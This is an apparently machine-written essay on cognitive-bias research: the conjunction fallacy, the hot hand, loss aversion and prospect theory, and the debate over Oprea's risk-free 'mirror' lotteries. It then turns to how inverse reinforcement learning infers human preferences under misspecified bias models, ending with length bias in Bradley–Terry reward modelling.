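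Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, objected to the norm. On the frequentist view of statistics, a probability is the share of cases in some class that have a given property. Linda is a single case, so she has no probability of being a bank teller, and the students broke no rule. He also cited an experiment by Klaus Fiedler (1988) that asked how many of 100 people who fit Linda's description are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active feminists. Asking about frequencies cut the error from about nine people in ten to about one in five.

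In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) replied that they had discovered the frequency effect themselves. In their 1983 paper, 65% of people estimated a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack at all. Only 25% made this error when asked how many of 100 men fell into each group. Kahneman and Tversky thought that the new wording helped people see that one group contains the other, and that an error is still an error even if a hint can remove it. They also asked about frequencies in a version of the Linda problem where each person saw only one of the two options. People who saw "bank tellers and active feminists" gave higher numbers than those who saw "bank tellers".

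Gigerenzer replied the same year, in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, that Kahneman and Tversky applied the rules of probability without regard to content. In ordinary English "probable" can mean plausible, and a feminist bank teller does make a more plausible ending to Linda's story. On this reading, people understand the question differently from the experimenter and answer it sensibly.

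Later experiments support part of this. In 2001 Barbara Mellers refereed a joint study by Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, a collaborator of Gigerenzer's. They found that the error can persist when the question is worded in frequencies, but still disagreed about why. Sides, Osherson and colleagues (2002), in *On the Reality of the Conjunction Fallacy*, dropped the word "probable" and had people choose between bets. Many still bet on the conjunction, although anyone who wins that bet would have won the simpler one too. It's hard to argue that this only looks like an error because the researchers applied the wrong norm. Gigerenzer was right that the wording makes a large difference, but the conjunction fallacy belongs in the catalogue, and its entry should list wording as one of its conditions.

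In *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018), Gigerenzer argued that the field has a "bias bias", a tendency to see biases where there are none, and used Miller and Sanjurjo's result as one of his examples. He made a related point about the gambler's fallacy, which the eight sequences above can illustrate. A head immediately followed by a tail appears in four of them, while two heads in a row appear in only three. People who feel that the first pattern is more likely to appear in a short sequence are therefore right, but a gambler who bets more on tails because the last flip was heads is still wrong.

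### What a catalogue must store

Suppose an AI system had loaded a catalogue of biases in 2010. An entry reading "people see streaks that aren't there" would have given it no way to discover the problem. If the entry had also recorded the norm (independent shots with a fixed chance of success), the number of shots per player and the exact comparison, the system could have checked the finding without new basketball data. It could have simulated players who shoot at random, run the same comparison on them, and found an average gap of −8 points where the researchers assumed zero.

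An automated system also needs to apply this check to its own discoveries. If it searched millions of short records for patterns and averaged them one person at a time, it would wrongly conclude that success makes failure more likely, and more records would make it more confident in that error.

The entry should also link to the raw data. Miller and Sanjurjo could correct the Cornell results for each player because they had data on every shot. For the Olympic players, they had to work from published averages because the researchers declined to share the data. The catalogue should record which studies use the same test, so that replications with a shared flaw don't count as independent confirmation. It should also record which other entries rely on the result. When the hot-hand evidence weakened in 2018, part of the support for the more general claim that people read too much into small samples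 weakened too.

For the conjunction fallacy, the details that matter are the exact question, whether the same people saw both options, and what the researchers took "probable" to mean. A system that had these details could narrow the entry when the frequency results came in, but a system that had only the name would have to keep the entry unchanged or delete it.

A simulation can expose a faulty test, but neither simulations nor more recorded shots can settle whether to judge the coach by what he believes about streaks or by how many points his team scores. The catalogue could hold both verdicts, each with its norm, and a system meant to help the coach would then have to find out which norm he cares about.

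## Loss aversion: a bias that replicates but varies in size and has no agreed cause

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Many people would turn down a coin flip that wins them $150 on heads and costs them $100 on tails, although it pays $25 on average. Loss aversion has a better record than the hot-hand fallacy, which lost much of its support when two economists corrected the original test. It appears in study after study, but its size changes with the task, and researchers still disagree about whether the people who show it are making a mistake.

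### Prospect theory

The idea of loss aversion comes from prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 as an alternative to expected utility theory. In expected utility theory, people multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest total. In prospect theory, people instead value gains and losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and replace each probability with a decision weight.

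In the 1992 version of the theory, the value function is

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x,

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x.

Because the exponent is below 1, each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before. The 2.25 is the loss-aversion coefficient, usually written λ. When λ is 1, gains and losses count equally. The weighting function turns a probability p into

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

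where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. It raises small probabilities and lowers large ones, so a 10% chance of a gain counts as about 19% and a 90% chance as about 71%. Tversky and Kahneman fitted these numbers to the choices of 25 graduate students.

For the coin flip above, the 50% chance of winning gets a weight of 0.42 and the 50% chance of losing a weight of 0.45. The $150 gain has a value of 82.2 and the $100 loss a value of −129.5. The total is

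0.42 × 82.2 − 0.45 × 129.5 ≈ −24,

so the person refuses. With λ at 1 the total would be about +8 and the person would accept, which means that loss aversion alone decides the matter. To make this person accept, the prize would have to rise to about $274.

Probability weighting does most of the work when a gamble has only gains or only losses. Here is what four gambles over $25 are worth to the same person:

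| Gamble | Average payoff | Worth to the person | Attitude to the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning $25 | $2.50 | $3.70 | Seeks it |
| 90% chance of winning $25 | $22.50 | $17.00 | Avoids it |
| 10% chance of losing $25 | −$2.50 | −$3.30 | Avoids it |
| 90% chance of losing $25 | −$22.50 | −$18.70 | Seeks it |

Economists call this the fourfold pattern. It could explain why the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance. The value of λ does not affect the table, because λ cancels out when every possible outcome is a loss and does not apply when every outcome is a gain.

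### The 1979 problems in 19 countries

According to IPS News' *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020), nobody had directly replicated the 1979 study until 2020, although many experiments had tested its ideas in other forms. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, then gave the original problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing little except the currencies.

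In one of these problems, people choose between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. In 1979, 80% took the certain amount, but when the same sums were losses, 92% preferred the gamble. Ruggeri and colleagues replicated the original result for 94% of the problems, though the effect was often weaker. They also tested 13 contrasts between problems, such as this one between gains and losses, and 12 replicated.

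Few entries on the lists of biases have been tested this broadly, and the replication is strong evidence that the general pattern is not peculiar to one country or decade. It is less direct evidence for loss aversion, because λ affects choices only in gambles that could end in either a gain or a loss, and none of the numbered problems in the 1979 paper offers such a gamble. The replication therefore mainly supports the reversal between gains and losses and the uneven treatment of probabilities.

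### How much the size varies

In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) collected 607 estimates of the loss aversion coefficient, λ, from 150 articles. The average was 1.96, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. That interval is for the average across all studies, so it is a poor guide to what one person will do in one task.

Walasek and Stewart (2015), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, changed their estimate of loss aversion by changing the gambles people saw. Participants accepted or rejected a series of gambles on coin flips. They looked loss averse when the largest gain was twice the largest loss. The effect disappeared when gains and losses covered the same range, and it reversed when the largest loss was twice the largest gain.

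Walasek and Stewart think people judge an amount by its rank among the other amounts they have seen. Suppose the gains on offer run from $12 to $40 in steps of $4, and the losses run from $6 to $20 in steps of $2. A gain of $24 is the fourth smallest of eight gains, and a loss of $12 is the fourth smallest of eight losses. Someone who goes by rank treats the two as equal, so a researcher who fits the usual model will report a λ of 2 for that person, even if they have no special dislike of losses.

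Quentin André and Bart de Langhe objected in 2021 that the groups had judged different sets of gambles and that, once the comparison accounts for this, the data give no evidence that loss aversion disappeared or reversed. Whether or not they are right, an estimate of λ from an accept-or-reject task depends on the gambles offered, so a system that records the estimate in its catalogue should also record those gambles.

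Trading experience also matters. In *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, John List (2003) randomly gave people at a sports-card show one of two collectibles and offered to swap it for the other. Because the items were assigned at random, about half of the people should have wanted to swap. About 45% of the professional dealers did, compared with about 23% of the other visitors, although visitors who traded often behaved much like dealers. Reluctance to part with something one has just received is called the endowment effect, and the standard explanation is that giving the object up feels like a loss.

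### The case against loss aversion

Gal and Rucker (2018), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, disputed that explanation and most others that rely on loss aversion. They argued that losses have no general tendency to outweigh gains. In their view, losses sometimes weigh more, gains sometimes do, and often there is no difference.

Much of their case is that researchers have confused loss aversion with inertia. Gal had earlier given the example of someone who owns a quarter minted in Denver and is offered one minted in Philadelphia. Most people wouldn't bother to swap, but that doesn't mean they dread losing the Denver coin. Inertia may also explain why a visitor keeps a collectible or why someone refuses a coin flip, since both choices leave things as they are. Gal and Rucker also pointed to experiments with small stakes in which people showed no loss aversion, and they complained that researchers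 had explained away such results as exceptions.

The replies mostly defended loss aversion as a real effect but not as a general rule. In a commentary published with the article, Simonson and Kivetz argued that it depends on circumstances. Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020) then tested some of those circumstances in *Moderating Loss Aversion*, using five samples totalling 17,720 people. People who knew more about what they were choosing were less loss averse, which is consistent with List's results for dealers, but people at every level of knowledge showed some loss aversion.

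That is a good answer to the claim that losses don't generally weigh more than gains. It is weaker on the point about causes, since someone who knows little about cars or collectibles also has more reason to stick with what they have. A catalogue could still keep the entry as a description of behaviour and list knowledge and stakes among its conditions, but it would be unwise to record "people dislike losses" as the reason.

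### Lotteries without the risk

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) proposed another cause. People may depart from a gamble's average payoff because working out what the gamble is worth to them takes effort, so they use a rough shortcut instead. To test this, Oprea needed tasks that were as hard to evaluate as gambles but involved no risk.

He described each gamble as a set of 100 boxes. In the lottery version, the participant gets the contents of one box chosen at random. If 90 boxes hold $25 each and the other ten are empty, the participant has a 90% chance of getting $25. In the deterministic mirror version, the participant sees the same boxes but gets their total contents divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. The mirror involves no risk, so a participant's attitude to risk is no reason to value it at anything other than $22.50.

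In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors, in random order. The fourfold pattern appeared in the lotteries, as expected, and also in the mirrors, where it was about 97% as strong.

Oprea measured loss aversion with gambles that had equal chances of a fixed loss and a gain that rose from one row of a list to the next. When the loss is $10, the mirror pays the gain minus $10, divided by two. At a gain of $14 this is $2 for certain, so refusing it means giving up $2. Yet people required larger gains in the mirrors, as they did in the lotteries, where estimates of λ ran from 1.5 to nearly 2. The effect was about 80% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

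The same people tended to show the pattern in both tasks. The correlation between a person's average deviation in mirrors and in lotteries was 0.62, and 82% of participants showed the pattern in mirrors. Only 14% showed it in lotteries but not in mirrors, as prospect theory would predict if it described tastes. Easier arithmetic made little difference. With students and five times the money, the mirror effects shrank to 82% of the lottery effects for the fourfold pattern and 54% for loss aversion. Changing how people reported their valuations had about four times the effect of removing the risk.

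Oprea concluded that these patterns are largely mistakes. But he noted that the somewhat stronger effect in lotteries might be a sign of a real dislike of losses.

### What the participants understood

The dispute that followed is mainly about whether participants understood what they were valuing. Before the valuations, they answered four questions about how a lottery pays and four about how a mirror pays. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed the data and found that 75% of participants had made at least one error on these questions. Among those who made none, the median valuation of a mirror was its true value, while the median valuation of a lottery followed prospect theory.

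Uri Simonsohn, one of the four critics, explained on the blog Data Colada how confusion could produce the result. Suppose 80 people in 100 value the 10% mirror correctly at $2.50, and the other 20 pick an amount at random between $0 and $25. The average valuation is

0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $4.50,

which looks like overweighting of a small probability. For the 90% mirror the same mixture gives $20.50 rather than $22.50, which looks like underweighting of a large one. As with Hilbert's noisy memory, random error turns into something that looks systematic because there is more room to err on one side than on the other. The median is right in both cases, which is why the critics preferred it.

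Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the result came mostly from the choice of the median. Even among people with no errors, the average valuation of every mirror deviated in the direction prospect theory predicts, as did about three quarters of the individual deviations. People who deviated more in mirrors still deviated more in lotteries. He added that the questions were meant to teach the payment rule, and that error rates on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first to the last.

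The lean is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who values the 10% mirror at random will answer above $2.50 nine times out of ten. The correlation is also weak evidence, because people who answer one set of tasks carelessly probably answer the other carelessly too. Oprea could accept some of this, since hasty and imprecise valuation is roughly what he means by a response to complexity. The disagreement is then about whether people value gambles as hastily and imprecisely in ordinary experiments as they did in his. The critics report that 21% of participants in Oprea's data gave incoherent valuations, such as a higher price for a 10% chance of $25 than for a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

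One way to avoid the problem is to have people choose between two options. Random picking then pulls the result toward an even split, so it can't produce the fourfold pattern. Wu (2025), in *No smoke with mirrors*, ran such a test with 30 choices. When the options were lotteries, people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones. When the options were mirrors, they treated unlikely and likely gains alike. But Oprea cites an earlier test by Ferdinand Vieider in which choices between mirrors were nearly identical to choices between lotteries.

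*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) is the largest later test, with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. It studied two patterns other than loss aversion that prospect theory is meant to explain. One is the avoidance of risk even when very little money is at stake. The other is the common ratio effect, in which people become more willing to take the riskier option when the chances of winning shrink by the same factor for both options.

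In their main experiment, Bernheim and colleagues had people choose between a certain amount and a gamble, and between the same options with the risk removed. In half the choices the safe option was worth $1 more on average than the alternative, and in the other half $1 less, so anyone who went by average payoff would choose it 50% of the time. Some participants also had to fill in a table before each choice with the chance of drawing each colour of ticket and its payment. The tables showed who had mistaken a risk-free task for a risky one.

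This happened in 12% of the risk-free tasks. In those tasks, people chose the "safe" option 71% of the time, about as often as in real gambles (74%). When they understood that there was no risk, they chose it 53% of the time. Another experiment used a format closer to Oprea's. With a prominent reminder that the task involved no risk, people again chose the "safe" option 53% of the time, compared with 76% for real gambles.

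Bernheim and colleagues also found that people who made no errors in the practice questions showed slightly more risk aversion in real gambles. They should have shown less if, as Oprea suggested, such errors are a mark of low effort.

These results greatly weaken the inference from mirrors to lotteries, at least for gambles over gains. They don't show whether people's choices in real gambles are wise. Loss aversion could turn out differently, because in Oprea's data it was the pattern that differed more between lotteries and mirrors, and nobody has yet tested it with the same checks on understanding.

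### Respecting a dislike or correcting a mistake

Suppose an AI assistant manages someone's money and must decide whether to accept the coin flip that wins $150 or loses $100. It has seen the person refuse many such bets and estimates λ at 2. For simplicity, we ignore the bend in the value function and the weighting of probabilities. If the person dislikes losses that much, the prize would need to be above $200, so the assistant should refuse the flip on the person's behalf.

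If 80% of the extra weight on losses is a mistake, the corrected λ is 1.2, the prize needs to be only $120, and the assistant should accept. If the share is 54%, as it was for Oprea's students, the threshold is $146 and the assistant should still accept, but only just. Oprea warns against reading the mirror results as a direct measure of mistakes in lotteries, so these percentages are only illustrative. The person has made exactly the same choices in every version, so the assistant could not tell which version it is in from more records of refused bets.

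The AI system could try to find out by offering twenty flips as a package instead of one at a time. A single flip has a 50% chance of losing money, while the package has only a 13% chance of losing money overall and pays $500 on average. A person who refuses each flip but accepts the package may have been judging each bet too narrowly. If the person understands the package and still refuses, that is better evidence of a real dislike of losses, although inertia could produce the same answer.

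Some people may not know what they want. Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, write that they couldn't say exactly which certain sum they would exchange for a 75% chance of $80. They suggest that some of these patterns reflect imperfect information about one's own best choice, rather than mistakes or unusual tastes. In their survey, people who were unsure of a choice gave the uncertain payoff as the most important reason about half the time. In about three quarters of those cases, they meant that the uncertainty made the best decision hard to identify. If a person is unsure in this way, an assistant that enforced or removed λ would be settling a question the person hadn't settled.

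Bernheim and colleagues argue for a high standard of proof before anyone overrules a choice, and consider it worse to call a sound choice a mistake than to miss a real one. An assistant could sensibly start by checking whether the person understands the options, as the tables did. This check would have changed little in their experiment. People filled in only 11% of the tables for real gambles incorrectly, and those who filled them in correctly avoided risk more often than those who didn't. But the same check missed a substantial share of the plain errors in the risk-free tasks, so a person who passes it may still be choosing badly.

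## Choosing from a fixed set of biases: inferring preferences and errors together

When someone refuses a series of coin-flip bets, an AI assistant needs a way to compare two explanations, that the person dislikes losses and that the person misjudges bets. One approach is to give a program several models of the person, each combining particular wants with particular errors, and have it calculate how well each model predicts what the person does. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) built such a program in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* for two kinds of error, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. The program can choose only among the errors its designers gave it, so it is a simple case of an AI system working from a catalogue.

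### Hyperbolic discounting

Most people care less about a reward the longer they have to wait for it. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward that is d days away counts for

1 / (1 + kd)

of its full value, where k sets how impatient the person is. Take k = 1, which keeps the arithmetic easy. A payment of $110 tomorrow is then worth $55 today, so the person would rather have $100 now. Asked instead to choose between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, the same person prefers the $110, because 110/32 is more than 100/31. When day 30 arrives, the person switches and takes the $100.

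The norm here is consistency over time. A person who discounts exponentially, multiplying a reward's value by the same factor for each day of waiting, never switches in this way, and no other form of discounting has this property. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the problem with a gym. Buying a membership costs 1 unit, exercising costs 16, and the benefit afterwards is worth 30, with one time step between each. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start:

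−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1.

Once the person has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person goes home.

Economists distinguish two kinds of hyperbolic discounter. A naive one expects to stick to their plan to exercise, so they buy a gym membership and never use it. A sophisticated one foresees that they will go home instead of exercising, so they don't buy a membership. Neither exercises, although both would have committed to it at the start if they could have.

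### Wants, beliefs and biases in one calculation

Each hypothetical person in Evans and colleagues' program is defined by five things: how much they value each outcome, what they believe about the world, their type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), their k, and how noisy their choices are. The noise follows the Boltzmann formula. The bias enters earlier, when the program calculates what each action is worth by discounting later rewards and forecasting the person's own later choices. The naive type forecasts these choices as if they will still measure delays from today. The sophisticated type resets the delay to zero at each future step, which is what the person will do when the time comes.

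The program then applies Bayes' rule:

P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person).

"Person" stands for one combination of wants, beliefs, type, k and noise. The result is a joint posterior, which gives a probability for every such combination, so it can represent conclusions such as "if she is naive, she prefers the café". Before seeing any actions, the program treats all values within fixed ranges as equally likely.

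Evans and colleagues tried the program on a small street map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. Each place gives some pleasure on arrival and some afterwards, so a donut can be tempting at close range but disappointing overall. In one scene, Alice takes the shortest route toward the café, passes the second donut shop and goes in. If she had wanted donuts from the start, she could have gone to the first branch, which was closer. The program infers that either her choices are very noisy or she is a naive discounter. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donut, since she set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donut when she passed the shop.

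In another scene, Beth takes a longer route to the café, bypassing the second donut shop. She could be a sophisticated discounter avoiding temptation. But if the noodle shop on her route is closed and she might not know it, the program's possible explanations also include that she wanted noodles and settled for the café.

### Comparison with human judges

Alice was fictional and had no real preferences to check the program's answers against, so Evans and colleagues compared them with people's judgments. They showed 120 participants two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, then told them that the person in the scene knew the area. These participants gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation as an explanation for Alice's route, and to avoiding temptation for Beth's.

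Another 71 participants had no such background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the program ranked the explanations similarly. It gave temptation a lower score because discounting explains these routes only if the café's value falls within a narrow range, and under Bayes' rule, an explanation is less probable if it depends on such a coincidence.

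In the last test, the same person chose the donut shop on two trips and took Beth's roundabout route to the café on a third. A program that counted choices would infer a preference for donuts. Evans and colleagues' program gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. The human figure had a margin of error of 7 points, which includes an even split, so the match is less impressive than it looks. Agreement with the judges also shows only that the program's inferences about other people are roughly those that people make. If human judges make the same mistake about why others act as they do, the program could reproduce it and still score well. Evans and colleagues name a better benchmark as a priority for later work.

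### Adding a bias to the set

A smaller version of Beth's detour shows what updating a catalogue involves. All the numbers in this example are made up.

Suppose a program has two possible explanations for a person's detour to the café. The detour could be a random slip, which would happen on 5% of trips, or the person could be avoiding a donut shop, as a sophisticated discounter would, and take the detour on 60% of trips. The program starts with a probability of 80% for the slip and 20% for avoidance. After one detour, it multiplies each starting probability by the chance of a detour under that explanation, which gives 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for the slip and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for avoidance. The probability of avoidance is therefore 0.12 / (0.04 + 0.12) = 75%. After four detours in a row, it is above 99.9%. Under both explanations, the person wants the café most.

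Now a researcher adds optimism bias as a third explanation. A noodle shop along the detour usually closes early. An optimistic person who wants noodles overestimates the chance that it is open, goes that way on 90% of trips, finds it shut and settles for the café. The researcher gives this explanation a starting probability of 10% and scales the other two down to 72% and 18%. The program then reanalyzes the same trips.

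| Explanation | Wants most | Two explanations, after 1 detour | Two explanations, after 4 | Three explanations, after 1 detour | Three explanations, after 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Café | 25% | under 0.1% | 15% | under 0.1% |
| Avoiding temptation | Café | 75% | over 99.9% | 46% | 26% |
| Optimism | Noodles | not in the set | not in the set | 38% | 74% |

The program's best guess about what the person wants has changed from the café to noodles without any new behaviour. More detours could never have led the original program to this guess, because leaving an explanation out gives it a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can't raise. The detours also gave little sign that an explanation was missing, because avoiding temptation predicted them fairly well.

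The researcher can check whether the new entry is worth adding by comparing the probability of the data under each set. The four detours had a probability of 2.6% under the old set and 8.9% under the new one, which favours the new set by about 3.4 to 1. A useless entry would do little harm by this measure. The enlarged set still gives 90% of its weight to the old explanations, so the probability it gives any data can never fall below 90% of the old figure. Ambiguity is a bigger problem, because each entry that fits the data implies its own account of what the person wants. A program that loaded all 240 entries on Wikipedia's list might be able to explain almost any action but reveal little about what the person wanted.

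Withdrawing an entry works the same way in reverse. If the evidence for optimism bias turned out to be as weak as the original evidence against the hot hand, the researcher might lower its starting probability from 10% to 2%. After the same four detours, the probability that the person wants noodles would be 34% instead of 74%. The program can make either revision only if it has kept a record of the trips, because it can't work out from the old posterior alone how well a new explanation would have predicted them.

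### What a missing entry costs

The original program in this example was misspecified, meaning that its set of models did not contain the process that produced the behaviour. Steinhardt and Evans gave a more worrying example in a 2017 essay, in which someone has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. People often do this with tasks they care about.

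Hyperbolic discounting can explain the delay. Suppose the work costs 1 unit, the finished paper is worth 2.4, the reward arrives the day after the work, and k is 1. Working today is worth −1 + 2.4/2 = 0.2. Planning to work tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.4/3 = 0.3, which looks better, so the person waits. The comparison is the same every day until the ninth, when the person can no longer put off the work and does it because 0.2 is better than nothing.

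Steinhardt and Evans compared two programs on this kind of behaviour. One allowed only for random noise, while the other also allowed for hyperbolic discounting. After six days of waiting, the first program wrongly assigned a very high probability to the person valuing the finished task less than the effort it took. When the person finished on the last day, the program attributed the whole sequence to noise. After nine days of observation, its estimate of the task's value was back to about where it had started. The program with discounting never assigned a high probability to the person not caring about the task.

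Better prediction would not necessarily expose such an error. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A program built on the assumption that the person enjoys boring tasks would predict 99% of the days correctly. A program that includes the goal but has a few details wrong could easily do worse. They also describe someone who keeps forgetting a password and resetting it. A program whose catalogue has no entry for forgetting might infer that the person likes resetting passwords.

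Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured the damage across a wider set of biases. They simulated the people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so inferences about it can't be scored. They started with the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the reward for the best available action plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to. They produced eight kinds of irrationality by changing one part of the equation at a time. For example, changing the probabilities of outcomes produces optimism or an illusion of control, and changing the rewards produces a version of loss aversion. Replacing the choice of the best action with a noisy choice gives Boltzmann rationality.

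When the simulated person had a systematic bias and the program assumed only noise, its inferences were often very poor. They could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its starting probabilities, because it assigned a high probability to the wrong answer. But in many cases, assuming the right type of bias at the wrong strength still gave much better results than assuming only noise. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, steep discounting and planning only a few steps ahead, was better than leaving short-sightedness out of the model.

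Chan and colleagues also found that a correctly modelled bias could make people's wants easier to infer. In their example, a driver who plans far ahead merges into traffic in much the same way whether or not they care about speed, so how they merge reveals little about what they want. A short-sighted driver tries to overtake if they care a lot about speed, and simply merges if they don't care about it. In their driving simulation, which had four possible sets of wants, the program typically gave the true set a probability of about 25% for long-sighted drivers, no better than guessing, and about 50% for the most short-sighted drivers.

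In the small random environments where Chan and colleagues ran their main tests, seven of the eight types of bias made inference easier than perfect rationality did, given enough data and the best strength for each bias. Many other strengths made inference harder, and loss aversion never made it easier. Each simulated person also had only one bias, while real people have several. The case for including known biases is still strong, because leaving one out harmed inference more than getting its strength wrong.

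### How accurate the entries have to be

No catalogue will describe anyone perfectly. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. They distinguish two ways to improve the model of a person: adding known biases by hand, as Evans and Chan did, or learning from data how preferences produce behaviour, without a fixed set of biases. Some error will remain either way, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred preferences. Researchers have reached answers that seem to conflict.

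In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one pessimistic result and one optimistic one. The pessimistic result concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of observed actions and any assumed model, a person could exist who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but wants something very different from what the program infers. Hong and colleagues constructed this person by altering the model's behaviour at exactly the observed actions. They consider it unlikely that a real person would differ from the model at exactly those points.

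Their optimistic result rests on a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward for an option rises, a person who has come to prefer it never switches back. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, won't choose vanilla because the chocolate got better. Under this condition,

average squared error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person,

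where c measures how strongly the condition holds. The error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Halving it halves the limit on the error in the inferred reward.

A limit that shrinks steadily can still be too high to be useful. For short-sightedness, Hong and colleagues also used the gap between the assumed and actual discount factors to derive a limit on the divergence. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, that limit is 500, while the divergence between always choosing one of the five actions and choosing among them at random is about 1.6. The theorem gives almost no practical assurance in this case, so most of the support for the optimistic view must come from the experiments.

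In simulated tasks with several biases, Hong and colleagues found that smaller errors in the model of the human went with smaller errors in the inferred reward. They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program that assumed near-perfect play would misjudge where they were trying to land. The researchers trained a model to imitate the players and mixed it in growing proportions with a model of near-perfect play. The larger the imitation model's share, the more accurately the program inferred the pad's position. But this mixing moved the model directly toward the observed behaviour. Adding one bias to a catalogue that still lacks others is not guaranteed to do the same.

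Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate are much less optimistic. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they worked out which errors the standard models tolerate. A program that assumes people are perfect tolerates none. A program that assumes Boltzmann rationality can still identify the best course of action as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other. To rank all possible courses of action correctly, it can be wrong only about β. The condition for identifying the best course of action allows a lot of random error, but a strong bias violates it. The student who usually starts a paper too late, for instance, takes the worse action most of the time.

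That analysis counted any difference in the ranking as a failure, however small. Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore measured the distance between two reward functions in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, using a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all courses of action identically. They found that if the program's discount factor is wrong by any amount, it cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, which they consider very large. With small changes in behaviour, a program using the Boltzmann model cannot guarantee an error below the maximum of 1.

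Suppose, for example, that a person's discount factor per step is 0.99 and the program assumes 0.98. The program could add to its inferred reward function a reward of 980 for entering some place and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. At a factor of 0.98 these cancel, since 980 − 0.98 × 1,000 = 0. The addition doesn't change the behaviour the program expects, so no behaviour could be evidence against it. At the person's real factor, though, a visit is worth 980 − 0.99 × 1,000 = −10. If both amounts were a thousand times larger, a visit would be worth −10,000, which could outweigh everything the person actually cares about.

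Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that only one reward function fits the data best. In their experiments, the program was given the form of the reward and had to estimate only a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, so it could not infer enormous rewards in strange places. Chan and colleagues' simulations were similarly restricted, with 64 possible reward functions in the random environments. Skalse and Abate object that in most real cases there is no single best fit, and that it's unclear when log-concavity holds. They accept that restricting the possible preferences could remove some of their own negative results, provided the true preferences are still included.

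Skalse and Abate's theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, but they don't show that inference usually fails. The experiments show that inference can work when the program already knows roughly what people might want. A system that uses a catalogue of biases therefore also needs sensible limits on what it assumes people might want. If those limits exclude something a person does want, the system will make the same kind of mistake as if a bias were missing from its catalogue.

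Even a correct entry for a bias may not be enough to work out what a person wants. The Skalse and Abate paper on discounting proves that behaviour alone generally cannot identify the best course of action for someone who discounts hyperbolically. Its gym example can be extended to show why. Suppose a second person enjoys owning a membership (+1), mildly dislikes exercise (−1) and gets no benefit from it afterwards. If both people are naive discounters with k = 1, each values buying at +1 at the start and exercising at −1 once they have the membership. They therefore behave identically, even in how often they make random slips. Yet the first person would be glad of help getting to the gym, while the second would rather be left alone. A program can favour one explanation by starting with a higher probability for it, but then the conclusion comes from the program's assumptions about what people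 want, not from the person's behaviour.

### Human ratings of language models

The most common use of a human choice model in AI today contains no systematic biases at all. To tune a language model on raters' comparisons, developers typically fit scores to the two answers, A and B, with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B))).

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β set to 1. If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 73% of the time, the formula scores the longer one a point higher, and training then pushes the language model toward longer answers.

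Developers could represent the bias as a separate length term in the formula, fit that term along with the scores, and leave it out when they train the model. In the example, the length term would account for the extra point, and the two scores would be equal. But this works only if the developers know that the answers were equally good. If raters want more detail, the same term would remove a real preference. The developers would need further evidence, such as careful expert grading, to tell whether the raters' choices reflect a bias or a preference.

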